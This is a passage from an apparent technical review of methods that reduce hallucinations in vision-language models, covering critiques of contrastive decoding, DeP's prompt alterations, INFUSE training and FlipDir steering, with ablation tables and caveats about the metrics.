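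Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. For questions the model had answered "yes", they checked whether the correction pushed harder against false yeses than against correct ones. The strength of the push separated the two with an AUROC of 52% for VCD, 64% for ICD and 69% for a method that keeps only the least informative image tokens, where 50% is chance. Whether the object was present explained less than 3% of the variation in how hard the correction pushed. In captions, random noise of the same size reduced invented objects at least as well as the real correction.

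Much of the improvement in captions came from a filter that these methods add. The filter removes unlikely words, which makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Jia and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, so this effect is less likely to explain DeP's gains. But neither critique tested DeP, and replacing its logit shift with random noise would be a useful check.

### Which half of the method does the work?

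Jia and colleagues removed each half of DeP in turn on LLaVA-1.5. Here are the results, with the hallucination rates converted back into questions:

| Version | F1 on POPE's popular questions | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.7 | 57 of 96 |
| Region step only | 80.9 | 53 of 96 |
| Logit step only | 81.6 | 51 of 96 |
| Both | 84.7 | 47 of 96 |

Each step helps by itself, and the logit step helps slightly more. On POPE, the full method's gain is larger than the two separate gains combined. A difference of two questions on MMHal-Bench is too small to rank the steps.

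The region step can reinforce some errors, which the average results could hide. Some errors, such as mistaking a papaya for apples, come from one misleading region. If attention stays on that region under every altered prompt, DeP counts it as an evidence region and strengthens its influence. The step therefore suits errors in which attention shifts with the wording, like the one about the glasses, better than errors caused by a stable resemblance.

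### How far the altered prompts are from rewordings

Jia and colleagues say their altered prompts preserve the meaning, but many would break the rules for a fair rewording. Suppose the question is "What is beside the wooden table?". Weakening an attribute might mean dropping "wooden", which is harmless if there is only one table. Inserting an associated object might mean changing "table" to "chair", but the new question is about something else and presupposes a chair.

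DeP also runs an object detector, a separate program that finds objects in images, and accepts a replacement word only if the detector doesn't find that object. This is meant to stop the altered question from shifting to something that is really in the picture. But it also means that a new question that presupposes the inserted object has a false premise, unless the detector missed the object. DeP's results are therefore evidence that misleading words can expose a prior, but much weaker evidence that harmless rewordings expose invented answers.

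The detector also gives DeP visual information that the unmodified model doesn't have. DeP uses the detector's findings to choose words for the altered prompts, so these findings affect the size and direction of the correction. The ablation removes each half of the method but keeps the detector, so it can't measure how much the detector contributes. A user with a good detector could use it directly to answer a question like "Is there a chair?"

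Jia and colleagues concede that DeP is weak on open requests such as "Describe the image in detail". These requests name no object or attribute to replace, so they are hard to alter without changing the task. This is a serious limit because models invent many of their objects in long descriptions. Jia and colleagues also concede that altered prompts can introduce new biases as well as reveal old ones.

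Both test models date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. DeP needs access to attention, internal vectors and logits, which rules out most commercial models. It is also slow because, by the steps above, each token takes six runs instead of one: an ordinary run, three with altered prompts and two with blurred images. The delay grows in proportion to the number of altered prompts, but with only one or two altered prompts, the results varied too much to be reliable.

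*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a correction tested on actual rephrasings, with the results scored for correctness as well as consistency. The method adjusts the model's parameters during use so that equivalent inputs get consistent answers.

### Training the model to have stable features

A developer can instead try to remove the instability during training. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called INFUSE. Like HalluVL-DPO, which trains against false premises, INFUSE changes the model's parameters and adds no computation when the model answers, but it alters images rather than questions.

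For each training image, INFUSE makes $K = 100$ copies with most of the patches hidden at random. It passes them through the encoder and connector to get vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and averages them:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

Training pulls the intact image's vector towards this average and pushes it away from its own value one training step earlier. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so averaging 100 copies gives a target with a tenth of the error of a single copy. For text, training pulls the vector for the model's own response towards the vector for a human-corrected response and away from the vectors for hallucinated responses. A second stage matches each image with its correct description and trains the model to write that description.

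Sarker and colleagues prove that stable features limit how much an altered image can change the probability of a hallucination. If $\mu$ is the average vector over all possible altered copies, and the model's output probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between vectors, then

$$\big|P(\text{hallucination} \mid z) - P(\text{hallucination} \mid \mu)\big| \le L\,\lVert z - \mu\rVert$$

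The bound doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, as the paper acknowledges. A model that invented a chair in every kitchen would satisfy it perfectly. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

On the description task of AMBER, the share of object mentions that were invented fell by about half:

| Model | Before training | After the stability stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
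| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

The responses stayed about as long as before and covered more of the real objects, so the models didn't improve by saying less.

Stability accounts for only part of the gain. The first stage produced between 14% and 37% of the fall in invented mentions and about half of the fall in the share of responses with a hallucination. That stage also trains the model on corrected and hallucinated text, which could reduce hallucinations without making its answers more stable. The ablation didn't test the second stage alone, so it doesn't show whether that stage works without the first.

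The altered images are also far from equivalent to the originals. INFUSE hides 97% of the patches, which leaves about 17 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, so most copies would lose a small fork completely. Even after training, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more when Sarker and colleagues added random noise to the test images. The share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, slightly above the untrained model's 36.4% on clean images.

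INFUSE's scores can't be compared directly with DeP's. Sarker and colleagues list VTI on LLaVA-1.5 at 82.6% on POPE's adversarial questions, while Jia and colleagues measured 74.4% for the same combination. Different editions of POPE may explain the gap, which is larger than DeP's whole gain. INFUSE's results on MMHal-Bench are also hard to rely on, because the paper gives an overall score of 3.78 for LLaVA-1.5 after training, but the scores for the eight types of question average 3.1.

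### Steering away from changed answers

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlipDir, which, like DeP, corrects the model while it is answering. FlipDir deals with answers that change after slight alterations to the image, such as a small change in exposure, JPEG compression or a smudge on the lens.

Such changes also affect commercial models. Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of each image in a set of science questions. At least one copy changed the answer to 9.6% of the questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

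To prepare FlipDir, they collected pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered copy that had changed the answer. They recorded the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two and found the eight directions that best summarised these differences over all pairs. If the columns of a matrix $U$ hold those directions, FlipDir replaces the internal vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha\,UU^{\top}h$$

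The product $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along the eight directions. FlipDir removes that part when $\alpha = 1$ and halves it when $\alpha = 0.5$.

FlipDir does this only when the model is unsure. The correction switches on when the two most likely next tokens are less than 0.3 apart in probability, and off when the gap exceeds 0.7. Jung and colleagues chose this rule after comparing the model's next tokens for original and altered images. Where the tokens differed, the gap was below 0.3 in 93% of cases, compared with 12% where they matched. This is direct evidence that the next token in vision-language models tends to change when the gap is small, though the comparison altered images rather than wording.

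FlipDir had the best score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and alteration, beating the strongest rival by an average of 2.8 points. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how many answers FlipDir kept on original images, how many it kept on altered images where the alteration had not changed the answer, and how many it restored where the alteration had changed the answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B and JPEG compression, these were 87.2%, 87.1% and 66.3%, which gives a score of 78.9.

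This score may overstate how useful FlipDir is. The unmodified model scores zero because it restores no changed answers, even though it keeps all the others. FlipDir restores 66% of the answers that compression changed, but loses about 13% of those that compression left unchanged. It therefore increases the number of answers that match the originals only if compression changes more than about 16% of all answers. FlipDir adds only about 8% to the computation for each token, but its directions need calibrating for each model, dataset and type of alteration.

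FlipDir counts an answer as restored when it matches the model's answer to the original image, even if that answer was wrong. For example, if a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, but answers "five" for a slightly darker copy of the image, FlipDir counts changing the answer back to "four" as a restoration.
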